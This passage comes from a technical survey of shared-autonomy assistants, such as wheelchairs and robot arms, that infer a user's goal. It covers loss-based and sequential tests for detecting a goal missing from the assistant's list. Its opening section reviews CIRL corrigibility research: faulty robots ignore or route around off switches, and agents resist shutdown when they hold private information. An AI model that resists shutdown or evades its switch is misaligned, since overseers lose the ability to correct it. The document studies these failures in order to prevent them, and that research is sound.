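*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes this objection with a series of small games. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a formal model in which a robot learns what a person wants while helping them. In the first game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error. A robot with this error believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Since both numbers exceed 1, it takes the risky action whatever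 the person tells it.

The person loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the robot can make up in the others. An off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that carrying on is worth more than being off. The assistant in the five-action example is in a similar position. A push towards A helps if the person wants A and does no harm if they want B, and the reverse holds for a push towards B, so pushing always looks better to the assistant than stopping.

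Carey then tried several repairs:

- Hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown command made the game worth 0.9 on average to a person who orders the safe action and then shuts down any robot that disobeys. But if the faulty robot could reach its goal by a route that avoided the switch, it took that route.
- A large reward for shutting down made the robot shut down even when it was working properly.
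- A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have earned gave unstable results. The robot left the switch alone if avoiding it cost slightly more, and avoided it if doing so brought a slight gain.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, separate module that programmers can verify and that works even if the robot's prior and reward function are wrong. On a wheelchair, this could be a switch that sets α to zero whatever the posterior is. Bypassing the switch is a risk mainly with assistants that can predict their own shutdown and plan to avoid it, which the arbitration rules described so far can't do.

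The check by Milli and colleagues, which counts the orders a robot would have followed, can't replace such a switch. Carey points out that the robot may fail to tell two actions apart. Suppose the wheelchair's software records "stop" and "slow down" as the same command and always responds by slowing down. The software could predict the person's commands perfectly and pass the check, yet never stop when told to.

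*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a later forum post, finds other conditions under which the off-switch result fails. In a game with many rounds, a robot told to shut down may stay on so that it can propose something else. In this case, the robot obeys again if the person can also answer "wait", which rejects the proposal without switching the robot off. According to the post, these failures are fairly mild, because the robot usually pauses instead of doing what the person has just rejected.

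That reassurance doesn't apply to Carey's faulty robot, which does exactly what the person rejected. A commenter on the post argues that human mistakes do little harm if the robot has an accurate model of them, and that the serious problem is an inaccurate model. But an accurate model isn't always enough. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work from the same year by Garber and colleagues, which found that even an aligned agent may resist shutdown if it has information the person lacks.

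Recent proposals make the response to "stop" independent of the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of problems, no single reward function can guarantee all the desired properties of an agent that accepts correction. It therefore uses several reward functions in strict order, with those for safety ahead of the one for the task. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the shutdown command works as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on what the robot is helping with. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still accepts Carey's objection that an agent with a wrong prior over a person's values or rationality can resist correction within the framework meant to prevent this.

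### How overriding a person reduces the evidence

An assistant that overrides or blocks a person also limits what it can learn from them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved a bound on this in November 2026. They define *goal revelation* as the mutual information between the person's goal and the sequence of states that follows. This is the average number of bits by which watching what happens reduces an observer's uncertainty about the goal. The bound is:

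goal revelation ≤ information the person's actual behaviour carries into the states ≤ empowerment

The first inequality holds because the goal can affect the states only through the person's actions. The second holds because empowerment is the maximum over all possible ways of acting, including the way the person actually acts.

For example, identifying one of four equally likely rooms takes 2 bits. If the assistant locks doors until the person has only one left-or-right choice, their empowerment is 1 bit, so their movements can't identify the room. If it locks every door, their movements reveal nothing. An assistant that blocks a person because it is sure of the wrong goal therefore also blocks evidence that could correct it.

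High empowerment doesn't guarantee that behaviour will reveal the goal. In the earlier example with seven irrelevant switches, goal revelation is zero under the policy with higher empowerment and 2 bits, the maximum for four goals, under the policy that makes the goals reachable. Revelation can also be low because different goals lead to the same behaviour, as C and D do at first.

High revelation also doesn't mean that people get what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface with two goals that delivers the intended one 90% of the time. Swapping the controls so that each command leads to the other goal leaves the trajectory just as revealing, but the person ends up at the wrong goal. So an assistant can't conclude from clear, purposeful movement that its help is working.

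The bound covers states, such as the wheelchair's position, but not the joystick commands. An assistant with 99.8% of the control can still record every upward press, even though the chair barely responds. This is another reason to infer goals from the person's inputs. But the person has to keep giving them, and someone who finds that pressing does nothing may stop, as the blocked person did in the grid world of Du and colleagues. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also assume a fixed list of goals. Their result supports leaving people able to act, but it doesn't provide a way to test whether the person's goal is missing from the list.

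Guaranteeing the person a minimum share of control can keep their commands effective. The systems in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* capped the assistant's share at 80%. In one task, participants had to grasp an object that was not on one assistant's list and stood behind two that were. That assistant was always confident that the goal was one of those two. The researchers say that participants could overcome it only because they kept at least 20% of the control.

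Participants still rated their frustration with this assistant at 5.28 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.61 when they steered alone, and none preferred it. The robot alternated between the two known objects while one participant tried desperately to direct it elsewhere, much as the wheelchair assistant could alternate between A and B.

A floor of 20% isn't enough to win a direct contest. If the person and the assistant push in opposite directions with equal force, the machine moves in the assistant's direction at 60% of full speed. The participants' commands probably succeeded partly because they also lowered the assistant's confidence, which the system calculates as:

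confidence = 0.3 × agreement with the person's command + 0.7 × exp(−distance to the object)

Agreement ranges from 1 to −1 for a full joystick command, so pushing directly away from an object instead of towards it immediately lowers the confidence by 0.6. The formula doesn't include earlier presses, so a correction doesn't have to outweigh them. However, close to an object the second term is almost 0.7, so even a push directly away leaves the confidence at about 0.4.

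### What silence means

Systems differ in what they do when the person lets go of the joystick. In both *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* and *Legible Shared Autonomy*, the assistant takes full control so that people can hand over the rest of the task, but this means that someone who only pauses to think also loses control. The arm in the study by Collier and colleagues moves only while the person is using the joystick, which is safer if the assistant has the wrong goal but more tiring if it has the right one.

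Silence can count as evidence if the model treats waiting as an action. The five-action example includes staying put, but its probabilities don't depend on what the assistant is doing, so every idle moment doubles the odds on A without good reason. A better model would compare how often people wait when the help is right with how often they wait when it is wrong.

Suppose that in any given second, people behave as follows (the rest of the time, they press in the direction of the help):

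| | Help is right | Help is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person opposes the help | 5% | 60% |
| Person waits | 70% | 20% |

Each second of opposition multiplies the odds that the help is wrong by 12, so two seconds multiply them by 144. Each second of silence then divides the odds by 3.5. Four seconds of silence therefore cancel the evidence from the two seconds of opposition, and the assistant concludes that the person has accepted the help.

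But the person may have given up. If people wait 90% of the time after resisting in vain, each silent second after a failed correction multiplies the odds that the help is wrong by 1.29. The same four seconds would then strengthen the case against the help instead of cancelling it. The assistant therefore needs one probability for silence after a failed correction and another for silence when there has been no conflict.

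These probabilities would have to come from observing people whose goals are known. Designers would also need to allow for people who are distracted, tired or unable to press the joystick at that moment. Until an assistant has such data, it seems safer to treat silence as weak evidence than as consent.

### Showing people what the assistant has inferred

People can correct a mistake sooner if they can see it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* conveys the inferred goal through the robot's motion. Suppose two objects stand close together and the robot takes the shortest path towards one of them. The person can't tell which one it is heading for until late in the movement. The system therefore scores each possible motion on progress towards the inferred goal and on this measure of clarity:

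clarity = ln P(motion | inferred goal) − ln P(motion | most easily confused goal)

The probabilities come from the same Boltzmann model that the system uses to interpret the person. A motion scores well if a person heading for the inferred goal would be much more likely to make it than a person heading for the alternative. The robot may therefore swing out to one side at first to show which object it has inferred is the goal.

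In a simulation, 20 people steered towards one of two neighbouring goals. The researchers paused each trial halfway through and asked participants whether the robot had understood them and which goal it had inferred.

| Weight on clarity | Said the robot understood them | Identified the inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 54% |
| Medium | 96% | 96% |
| High | 99% | 99% |

Without the clarity term, participants did little better than guessing between the two goals. Some participants in the simulation found the robot too assertive when the weight was high. In a second study, 15 people used a real robot arm. Clear motion reduced their joystick effort by 27%, but trials took 12% longer because the arm no longer took the shortest path.

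Belsare and colleagues displayed the inferred goal on a screen or announced it through headphones. Their 25 participants used a robot arm to put groceries on shelves and sort recycling. A simple display drew a box around the object with the highest confidence, while a detailed one showed every candidate with its confidence score. The spoken versions were similar. All these conditions used the same inference and control software.

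All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time that the robot correctly predicted the person's goal (p < 0.05 in both tasks). They also reduced the number of times the prediction changed (p < 0.01). The four kinds did not differ significantly from one another, so showing the full belief had no clear advantage over showing the top goal. About half the participants preferred the detailed display for shelving, but only 16% did for the more cluttered sorting task, where about half preferred the simple one. Trust increased significantly only with the simple display in the sorting task.

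Neither study tested an assistant that was confident in a wrong goal because the right one was missing. *Legible Shared Autonomy* warns that clear, forceful motion could make such a mistake harder to ignore. A box around A would show the person heading for C that the assistant is wrong, but they still couldn't choose C with the joystick. A "none of these" button could fix this if it acted on the separate probability that the help is wrong.

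Displays may also change what the person's commands mean. Belsare and colleagues attribute the steadier predictions to people adjusting their steering in response to the feedback. Someone might press right just to make a box around A disappear, and the assistant would count that as evidence for B.

### When the correction is mistaken

An assistant shouldn't treat every correction as true. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is going too fast in snow. It should let its owner take over, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. People also misremember facts, and a robot that believes their mistakes may replace a good plan with a bad one.

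Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, let a simulated household robot accept a spoken correction, reject it, inspect the world or ask the speaker. The robot starts with a probability π that the correction is true, and compares the expected losses:

loss from accepting = (1 − π) × cost of accepting a false correction

loss from rejecting = π × cost of rejecting a true one

In one example, a speaker says that the saltshaker is in a particular cabinet. The robot has no evidence either way, so π is 0.5. Either mistake would mean a loss of 1, so accepting and rejecting the correction both have an expected loss of 0.5. Asking has a loss of 0.25 and looking has a loss of 0.10, so the robot opens the cabinet. It finds a bottle and a plate but no saltshaker, and rejects the correction.

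When the robot used knowledge of where objects are usually kept to set π, it needed to check and ask less than when π was always 0.5. It judged 98.8% of corrections correctly across 340 new scenarios. It remains unclear how much inspecting the world adds to asking, because a comparison with a method that had the same knowledge but couldn't inspect was inconclusive. The tests used a text simulation with programmed speakers, who make simpler mistakes than people do.

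This method suits factual claims, which the robot can check by looking. When someone in the wheelchair says "I don't want to go to A", the assistant can't check that by looking, and the person knows what they want better than the assistant does. The assistant may have misheard, but it can find out by asking.

The assistant can use the same comparison of losses to decide when to obey "stop". In an empty hall, a needless stop wastes a few seconds, while ignoring a genuine command could take the person somewhere they don't want to go. If ignoring a genuine "stop" is 20 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the assistant should obey whenever the chance that the command is genuine exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, because the desirable response may vary with them. Halfway across a busy road, stopping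 needlessly might be as bad as ignoring a genuine "stop", which would raise the threshold to 50%.

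## Deciding when the evidence justifies a switch

An assistant can use the same comparison of losses to decide when to stop pursuing an inferred goal, even if nobody tells it to stop. But it first has to work out why the person's actions fit the goals on its list badly. β can be low because the person is clumsy, because their goal has changed, or because their goal isn't on the list. Only a missing goal is a reason to distrust the whole list.

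### Three causes of a low β

The three causes differ in how β changes over time. If the user is clumsy, β stays low on every task, including tasks whose goal the assistant knows. If the user switches from one listed goal to another, β dips, then recovers once the assistant has seen enough of the new behaviour. If the new goal is missing from the list, β drops for every listed goal and stays low.

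Suppose that in the five-action example the assistant estimates β from the last ten presses and records the higher of its estimates for A and B. If everyone presses at their average rates, it gets these values:

| Person | Before the change | Five presses after | Ten presses after | Next task, with a known goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user who switches from A to B | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
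| Ordinary user who switches from A to C | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 |
| User with a tremor who wants A throughout | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Five presses after the change, the estimates are nearly the same for all three people. The assistant can tell the people apart only by waiting or by knowing how each person normally steers.

Some cases stay ambiguous even then. A new user has no history, so someone who sets off for C at once may look like someone with a tremor. A muscle spasm or tiredness can lower β for every listed goal halfway through a task, just as a missing goal does. A detour around a wet patch looks like a missing goal until it ends, and then like a change of goal. If the missing goal lies close to a listed one, β hardly drops.

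### Calibrating the assistant to one user

An assistant needs a baseline β for each user to recognise an unusual one. Jain and Argall, in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, fitted a single β of 0.045 to pilot data and used it for everyone. Jain (2019), in *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, then fitted a separate β for each user of a robot arm.

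The participants were 24 people without motor impairments and 6 with spinal cord injury, muscular dystrophy or cerebral palsy. Half of each group used a joystick and half used a sip-and-puff device, which people control by inhaling and exhaling through a tube. Each person first steered the arm to known goals in a training task. Jain then chose the β that gave the lowest *log-loss*:

log-loss = average of −ln(probability that the assistant gave to the true goal)

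Log-loss averages a penalty over predictions. The penalty is 0.11 when the true goal was given a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 when it was given 0.1, so confident mistakes count heavily. On the main tasks, log-loss was significantly lower with each person's own β than with values fitted to other participants (p < 0.001). The fitted β values were higher for joystick users than for sip-and-puff users.

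This is good evidence that people differ enough to make a shared β a poor baseline. But Jain chose each β to make goal inference accurate, not to describe how much a person's steering normally varies. Setting an alarm also requires that normal range, and measuring it would take several known tasks on different days. The values also don't transfer between systems, because β depends on how each system scores an action. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* fitted a β of 10 to its cursor movements, 200 times Jain and Argall's value, but this doesn't mean its users steered that much better.

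The baseline should probably also be specific to the device. Among Jain's participants with impairments, goals were often harder to infer from the joystick than from the simpler sip-and-puff device, perhaps because tremor or limited hand movement made the joystick signal noisier. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) reports that measures of how people operate a robot arm differ between people with and without spinal cord injury, and between interfaces. Some measures correlate with how difficult users find the task, so a steady low β may be a reason to give more help.

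*Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) models the action a person intended separately from the one the device measured. Such a model could explain errors that always go in the same direction. If someone's hand often slips upwards when they mean to press left, their upward presses look like evidence for C until the assistant learns about the slip.

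### Weighing the gain against the loss

Suppose that directed help gains G per press if the person's goal is on the list and loses L per press if it isn't, compared with giving no directed help. If p is the probability of misspecification, then:

expected gain from directed help = (1 − p) × G − p × L

This is negative, and the assistant should leave directed help, when:

p > G / (G + L)

With G = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 10%. In the five-action example, "none of these" starts with a probability of 1%, and three upward presses raise it to 2.6%, 6.1% and then 12.6%. The assistant should therefore switch at the third press.

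There are reasons to set L well above G. Jain and Argall stress that help towards the wrong goal is usually worse than no help. They also asked 12 people to watch a robot arm replay 30 recorded movements and name the arm's goal. The observers often said they were unsure, and they named the right goal more often than a wrong one.

L also depends on where the machine is. At the top of a staircase, where a wrong push could cause an injury, L might be 99. The threshold falls to 1%, and a single upward press is enough to cross it. If another kind of help is worth F per press whatever the goal, the threshold becomes (G − F) / (G + L). An F of 0.5 halves the threshold from 10% to 5%, and the assistant switches at the second press.

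With a prior of 0.1% instead of 1%, the assistant crosses the 10% threshold at the sixth press. A designer could estimate the prior from how often earlier users wanted something that wasn't on the list.

The rule covers only the risk that the list is wrong, but pushing towards A also does harm if the person wants B. If the loss from that mistake is also L, the assistant should push towards A only while A's own probability is above 90%. In this example, it never gets that high.

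Jain and Argall set the amount of help by the gap between the probabilities of the two leading goals. Help starts when the gap exceeds 30% and reaches its maximum, 70% of the command, when the gap exceeds 90%. They also assume a 10% chance at each step that the person has changed goals. With those settings, a single upward press in the five-action example produces a gap of 33%, so help towards A begins immediately. Later presses widen the gap to about 80%. Raising these thresholds wouldn't solve the problem, because the gap depends only on the posterior.

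*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) derives optimal rules for handing control back and forth when the person's control and the robot's have different costs and the person can override the robot. It assumes that the person and the robot share an objective, so it doesn't address when a robot should doubt its objective.

### A test with a limit on false alarms

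The cost rule needs a prior and two costs. A designer who doesn't know these can instead limit how often the assistant raises a false alarm. The assistant keeps a running product for each listed goal. After each press, it divides the probability of that press under random choice by its probability under the goal, and multiplies the goal's product by the result. It raises the alarm when every product exceeds 100.

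In the five-action example, each upward press doubles the total for A and quadruples the total for B. A's total reaches 64 at the sixth press and 128 at the seventh, when the alarm goes off.

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain such totals as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis at fair odds. Here the hypothesis is that the person wants A. A press to the left cuts the gambler's money to a third, and any other press doubles it. If the person does want A, each press multiplies the money by 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 2 = 1 on average, so the gambler can't expect to profit. By *Ville's inequality*, the gambler then has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying their money by 100, however long the game lasts.

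The 1% limit also holds for the whole list. Whichever listed goal is true, a false alarm requires that goal's own total to exceed 100, which has a probability of at most 1%. The assistant can check after every press and the limit still holds. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as an extension of Markov's inequality. Markov's inequality would give the same limit only for a single check, made at a time fixed in advance.

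The true false-alarm rate is usually lower than the limit because the totals jump past 100 instead of landing on it. When someone wants A, the total for A reaches 100 at some point in about 0.8% of cases. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a test can use a lower threshold if its time limit is fixed in advance. If a task lasts at most ten presses, a threshold of 64 still keeps false alarms below 1% for both A and B, and the alarm goes off at the sixth press.

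The cost rule triggers four presses earlier than the test with a threshold of 100, but its guarantee is weaker. To cross the 10% line, the presses need to be only 5.5 times as probable under random choice as under A, so Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm to about 18%. The cost rule may still be the better choice, because a needless switch gives up a gain of 1 per press, while a missed switch loses 9. By the seventh press, the probability of "none of these" is already 72%.

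### When β is unknown

The 1% limit depends on the assumed β. It still holds if someone who wants A presses left more than 60% of the time, because the gambler then loses money on average. If they press left less often than that, the gambler makes money. The user with a tremor presses left 30% of the time, so each press multiplies A's total by 1.5 on average, and the user will almost certainly trigger a false alarm eventually, typically after about 30 presses.

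Calibration restores the limit but makes the test much slower. With a personal β of 0.30, a left press has probability 0.30 under A, and each other press has probability 0.175. Each upward press now multiplies A's total by only 1.14, so the alarm takes 35 of them. If the user's tremor also affects their steering towards C, and only 30% of their presses go up, the alarm takes about 117 presses on average. People who steer poorly provide less evidence per press, whatever the threshold.

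Without calibration, the assistant could test every β at once and raise the alarm only if the totals exceed 100 for all of them. Random choice then no longer works as the comparison. It is the same as β = 0, for which the total would always stay at 1. The assistant can instead compare the listed goals with a prediction that it learns from the person's own presses:

predicted probability of an action = (number of times chosen so far + 1) / (number of presses so far + 5)

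The prediction for an upward press is 1/5 at first, then 2/6 after one upward press and 3/7 after two. Adding 1 to each count keeps every probability above zero. Ramdas and colleagues warn that predicting from raw frequencies can give an action a probability of zero. If the person then took that action, the gambler would lose everything and could never recover.

The assistant multiplies the predicted probabilities of the presses the person made, then divides by the highest probability of the whole sequence under any listed goal and any β. For a run of upward presses, that highest probability comes from β = 0, which gives each press a probability of 0.20. The ratio is 74 after six presses and 237 after seven. The alarm still goes off at the seventh press, but the assistant no longer has to assume a β.

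The user with a tremor now has at most a 1% chance of triggering the test. The test also catches the person who alternates between left and up on the way to an unlisted goal, even though their β of 0.77 looked almost normal. It does so by the eighteenth press at the latest, because the Boltzmann model predicts that someone who wants A will spread their other presses evenly whatever their β is, and this person's other presses all go up.

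The method still assumes that β stays constant during the run, so a spasm can cause a false alarm. A detour or a hand that always slips upwards can also cause one. The presses must also be separate decisions, or the model must allow for how each one depends on the last. If the software read the joystick ten times a second and counted every reading as a new press, holding it upwards for 0.7 seconds would set off the alarm.

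### Detecting a change halfway through a task

A test that begins at the start of the task reacts slowly if the person first pursues a listed goal. Suppose they press left ten times and then set off for C. The left presses cut A's total to 1/59,049, and it then takes 23 upward presses to raise it to 100.

*CUSUM*, a standard method for detecting changes, prevents this by never starting from a total below 1:

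new total = ratio for the latest press × the larger of 1 and the old total

The total for A then passes 100 at the seventh upward press, however many times the person has pressed left. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo note in *E-detectors* (2022) that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given frequency of false alarms if one knows how the data behave before and after the change. An assistant doesn't know how someone with an unlisted goal will behave, so this result doesn't fully apply.

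Restarting also weakens the guarantee, because every restart is another chance for a false alarm, and over a long enough period one is certain. Designers therefore set the *average run length*, the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. Shin and colleagues show how to guarantee an average run length at least as large as the threshold. A threshold of 100 guarantees an average of only 100 presses, or less than two minutes at one press per second. A threshold of 10,000 guarantees nearly three hours, but the alarm for C takes 14 presses instead of 7. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that methods limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm often take longer to detect a change.

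With several goals, the assistant should start a new copy of the whole test at every press and raise the alarm only if all the totals within one copy exceed 100. Running a separate CUSUM for each goal can cause false alarms. Suppose someone presses left twelve times and then switches from A to B. By the seventh press to the right, A's total is 128, and B's total grew so much during the left presses that it is still 1,024. Both exceed 100, so the separate CUSUMs raise the alarm even though B is on the list. With the copies, this switch would not raise the alarm, but a switch to C still would after seven presses.

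### Separate thresholds for leaving and resuming

If the assistant leaves and resumes at the same threshold, it may keep switching. Genua and colleagues note that abrupt changes between manual and automatic control can disorient users. The cost rule can include this as a cost c for each switch, divided by the number of presses that the assistant expects to stay in the new mode:

leave directed help when p > (G + c) / (G + L)

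resume it when p < (G − c) / (G + L)

With G = 1, L = 9 and c = 0.5, the assistant stops goal-based help when the probability of "none of these" rises above 15% and resumes it when the probability falls below 5%. Suppose the person presses up four times and then alternates between left and up. Starting with the fourth press, the probability is 23%, 10%, 18%, 7%, 13% and 5%, with the 10% and 5% rounded up from slightly lower values. With a single threshold of 10%, the assistant would stop goal-based help at the third press and then switch five more times. With two thresholds, it stops at the fourth press and resumes once.

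Resuming here may be a mistake, since the person could be heading for an unlisted goal up and to the left. Two thresholds prevent flickering but don't make p more accurate. The sequential test can't decide when to resume, because it can reject the listed goals but can't confirm one. A total below 100 may just mean the person has pressed too few times.

### Measuring delay against harm

A delay of seven presses is harmless if the assistant does nothing serious in that time. In the earlier example with an entropy-weighted bonus, after the third upward press a push to the left became worth more than opening the door. The cost rule with a single threshold reacts at that press, so the assistant never pushes towards A. With the sequential test, the assistant pushes towards A after each press from the third to the sixth, before the alarm stops it.

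Whether four pushes matter depends on when the first irreversible action happens. That action might be a wheelchair rolling off a kerb or a robot arm tipping a cup. A designer should therefore measure how often the alarm comes before that action, as well as the average delay. The average can look good when most alarms come early, even if a few come after the cup has tipped.

The assistant could also delay the irreversible action. If the cup would tip at the fifth press and the alarm needs seven, waiting for two more presses may do very little harm. The cost rule produces this delay automatically if L rises as the action approaches.

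### Combining signals that overlap

An assistant may have several signs that its help is wrong, such as unlikely presses, a large angle between its commands and the person's, or the word "stop". Multiplying the evidence from these signs is correct only if each one adds new information. Suppose five upward presses give a total of 32 against A, and the angles during the same five presses give 40. Multiplying them gives 1,280 and sets off the alarm, but this counts most of the evidence twice because both signs come from the same movements.

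Ramdas and colleagues show that averaging such totals is valid however strongly they depend on each other, as long as the designer fixes the weights before seeing the data. The average here is 36, so there is no alarm yet. Averaging delays the alarm only slightly. If the angles were useless, the total from the presses would have to reach 200 instead of 100, which takes one more upward press.

New evidence can still multiply the total if the model calculates the probability of that evidence given everything that came before. As in the earlier example, suppose people say "stop" in 20% of seconds when the help is wrong and 1% when it is right. A "stop" then multiplies the total by 20, and each quiet second multiplies it by about 0.81. If someone presses up once a second and says "stop" with the fourth press, A's total reaches 169, and the alarm goes off three presses earlier than it would from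 the presses alone. These fixed percentages are wrong if the same cause produces both the presses and the "stop". For example, a wet patch on the way to A might make the person press up and say "stop", so the 1% figure would be too low after some upward presses.

Existing systems often assume that their observations are independent. Genua and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the operator's gaze and movement, and Jain and Argall do the same with commands and distance to the goal. But the distance depends on past commands and on the robot's help. Jain and Argall also average the commands over two seconds, so successive observations share much of their data. Treating this evidence as independent may do little harm when the only task is to rank listed goals, but it would make a 1% limit on false alarms meaningless.

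### Testing the alarm by removing goals

The usual measures of goal inference don't show whether an alarm works. Log-loss is calculated from the probability assigned to the true goal, and a goal that isn't on the list has no assigned probability. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) counts the steps until a robot first identifies a person's new goal, and measures how far through the task the robot makes its last wrong guess. Both measures are useful when a person switches between listed goals, but a robot can't correctly guess a goal that isn't listed.

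A simple test is to record people heading for each known goal, remove one goal at a time from the assistant's list, and replay the recordings of people who wanted the missing goal. *WoRD* (2026) did this in 200 test episodes, each with a list of one real alternative and two goals away from the person's path. The methods that relied on hand-specified reference trajectories became confidently wrong. They had also been fully confident when the list contained the true goal and added irrelevant ones, so high confidence did not show that the list was complete.

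For an alarm, the test should record how often it goes off, how many presses it takes and whether it comes before the first irreversible action. Rerunning the same recordings with the full list gives the false-alarm rate. Results for people with and without motor impairments should be reported separately, because false alarms can be frequent for the people who need the most help even when the average rate is low. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a false alarm, far more than most studies of shared autonomy could provide for one group of users.

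Removing known goals can also make detection look too easy. If the designers remove A, only B is left, and someone who mostly presses left is easy to tell apart from someone who wants B. The alarm goes off at the fourth press in about two thirds of runs, compared with the seventh press for C when A and B are both listed. Missing goals are hardest to detect when they lie close to a listed goal or beyond it, so the test should include goals in both positions. Replayed recordings also leave out how people react to wrong help, so a final test needs people to steer with the assistant while their goal is missing from its list.

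## What the assistant should do once it doubts its goal set

An alarm gives the assistant a reason to stop acting on the goal it inferred, but the person may still need help. Suppose the sequential test in the five-action example raises an alarm at the seventh upward press. The assistant could discard the presses it can't explain, return to its prior, ask a question, hand back control or try to raise the person's empowerment.

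### Five responses to the same alarm

| Response | Serves the person when | Repeats the harm when |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the unexplained input and carry on | Someone set the task separately | The assistant inferred the task from that input |
| Return to the prior | The person has moved on to another listed goal | Their goal is missing from the list |
| Ask | They can answer easily and can say "neither" | The question offers only listed goals |
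| Hand back control | They can manage alone | The assistant has already blocked their way |
| Raise empowerment | They lack options | The new options are useless, or they want to give some up |

Bobu and colleagues' robot arm does roughly the first of these. It learns little from a push it can't explain and carries on moving the cup. The researchers had given the arm its task, so such a push cast doubt on how the arm was carrying the cup, not on where the cup should go. The wheelchair assistant, however, has only the task it inferred. If it discards every press from the eighth onwards, the odds on A stay at 128 to 1, the assistant keeps pushing left, and the person can no longer use the joystick to change the goal it infers.

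Returning to the prior removes the false certainty but keeps the model that produced it. A and B are equally probable again, so the entropy-weighted bonus returns to full weight and the assistant opens doors. After three more upward presses, the assistant again values a push to the left more than opening a door, but the test takes seven presses to raise an alarm. An assistant that resets after every alarm therefore pushes left after four of every seven presses for as long as the person heads for C. A reset does work well when the person has switched between listed goals. If someone turns towards B after ten presses to the left, B becomes more probable than A after twelve presses to the right without a reset, or after one press with a reset.

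Asking a question can give the assistant as much evidence as several presses. After the third upward press, "none of these" has a probability of 12.6%. If people answer correctly 95% of the time and this person says they want neither A nor B, the probability rises to 73%. A question that offered only A and B would get another wrong answer from someone who wants neither. Questions also interrupt people, which is why *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* looks for help that doesn't require asking.

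Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, calculate how often a robot should ask for confirmation. A person wants one of two things and makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and each step of delay multiplies the value of the result by γ. If the robot acts only after the person has given the same answer k times in a row, and starts again otherwise, the value to the person is:

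γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / [1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ)]

With ε = 10% and γ = 0.99, this is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two. One confirmation is therefore best. The calculation assumes the robot understands both orders, so it covers slips but not a goal the robot has never heard of.

Zurek and colleagues' assistant hands back control when β̂ is low, and Fu and colleagues' system does the same when the person's input matches none of its proposed goals. This is safe for people who can steer well, but it doesn't undo what the assistant has already done. If the assistant has shut the door to C, a person with full control of the chair still can't get through.

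It also leaves people who steer badly without help. In Du and colleagues' lunar-landing game, a simulated pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time landed in 11.6% of attempts alone. With a software copilot that couldn't see the landing site, it landed in 8.5%. Adding an empowerment term to the copilot's reward raised the figure to 30.7%. Another simulated pilot, which tended to repeat its last action, gained nothing from the added term. Twenty human players landed 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment one (p < 0.0001). Both copilots also earned a reward for landing at the right site, so these results don't show what empowerment achieves by itself.

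An assistant can combine these responses. In the hall, it could leave the steering to the person, open doors, and ask one question that allows "neither" as an answer. Then it wouldn't push the person anywhere while in doubt, and someone too weak to open a door would still get through.

### A bonus that follows the probability of misspecification

The entropy-weighted bonus fails because its weight comes only from the posterior over listed goals. Let m be the estimated probability of misspecification, for example the posterior probability of "none of these". A reformed bonus would use both:

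reward = expected reward over the listed goals + w × [m + (1 − m) × Ĥ] × the person's empowerment

The expected reward weights each listed goal by its probability, and these probabilities now add up to 1 − m, where m is the probability that the list is wrong. The assistant computes Ĥ over the listed goals alone, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. Empowerment should get its full weight if the list is wrong, and the old rule applies if the list is right. The two formulas agree when m is zero.

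At the tenth upward press, m is 95.4% and Ĥ is 0.011, so the bracket comes to 0.954. With w = 2, opening a door that adds one bit of empowerment is worth 1.91 and a push to the left is worth 0.08. The earlier presses are less reassuring:

| Upward presses | m | Door, old bonus | Push left, old bonus | Door, reformed bonus | Push left, reformed bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.00 | 0.90 | 2.00 | 0.89 |
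| 3 | 12.6% | 1.01 | 1.59 | 1.13 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 38.5% | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| 6 | 56.0% | 0.23 | 1.76 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 95.4% | 0.02 | 1.79 | 1.91 | 0.08 |

The assistant still pushes left after the third, fourth and fifth presses because the formula counts a push towards the wrong place as useless rather than harmful. To include the harm, a designer can subtract m × L from the value of every push. If L is nine times the gain from a correct push, as in the cost rule, it is 16.1. A push to the left at the third press is then worth −0.63, and the assistant never pushes this person left. Someone who does want A loses very little, because after their first press to the left a push is still worth 1.54, compared with 0.79 for the door.

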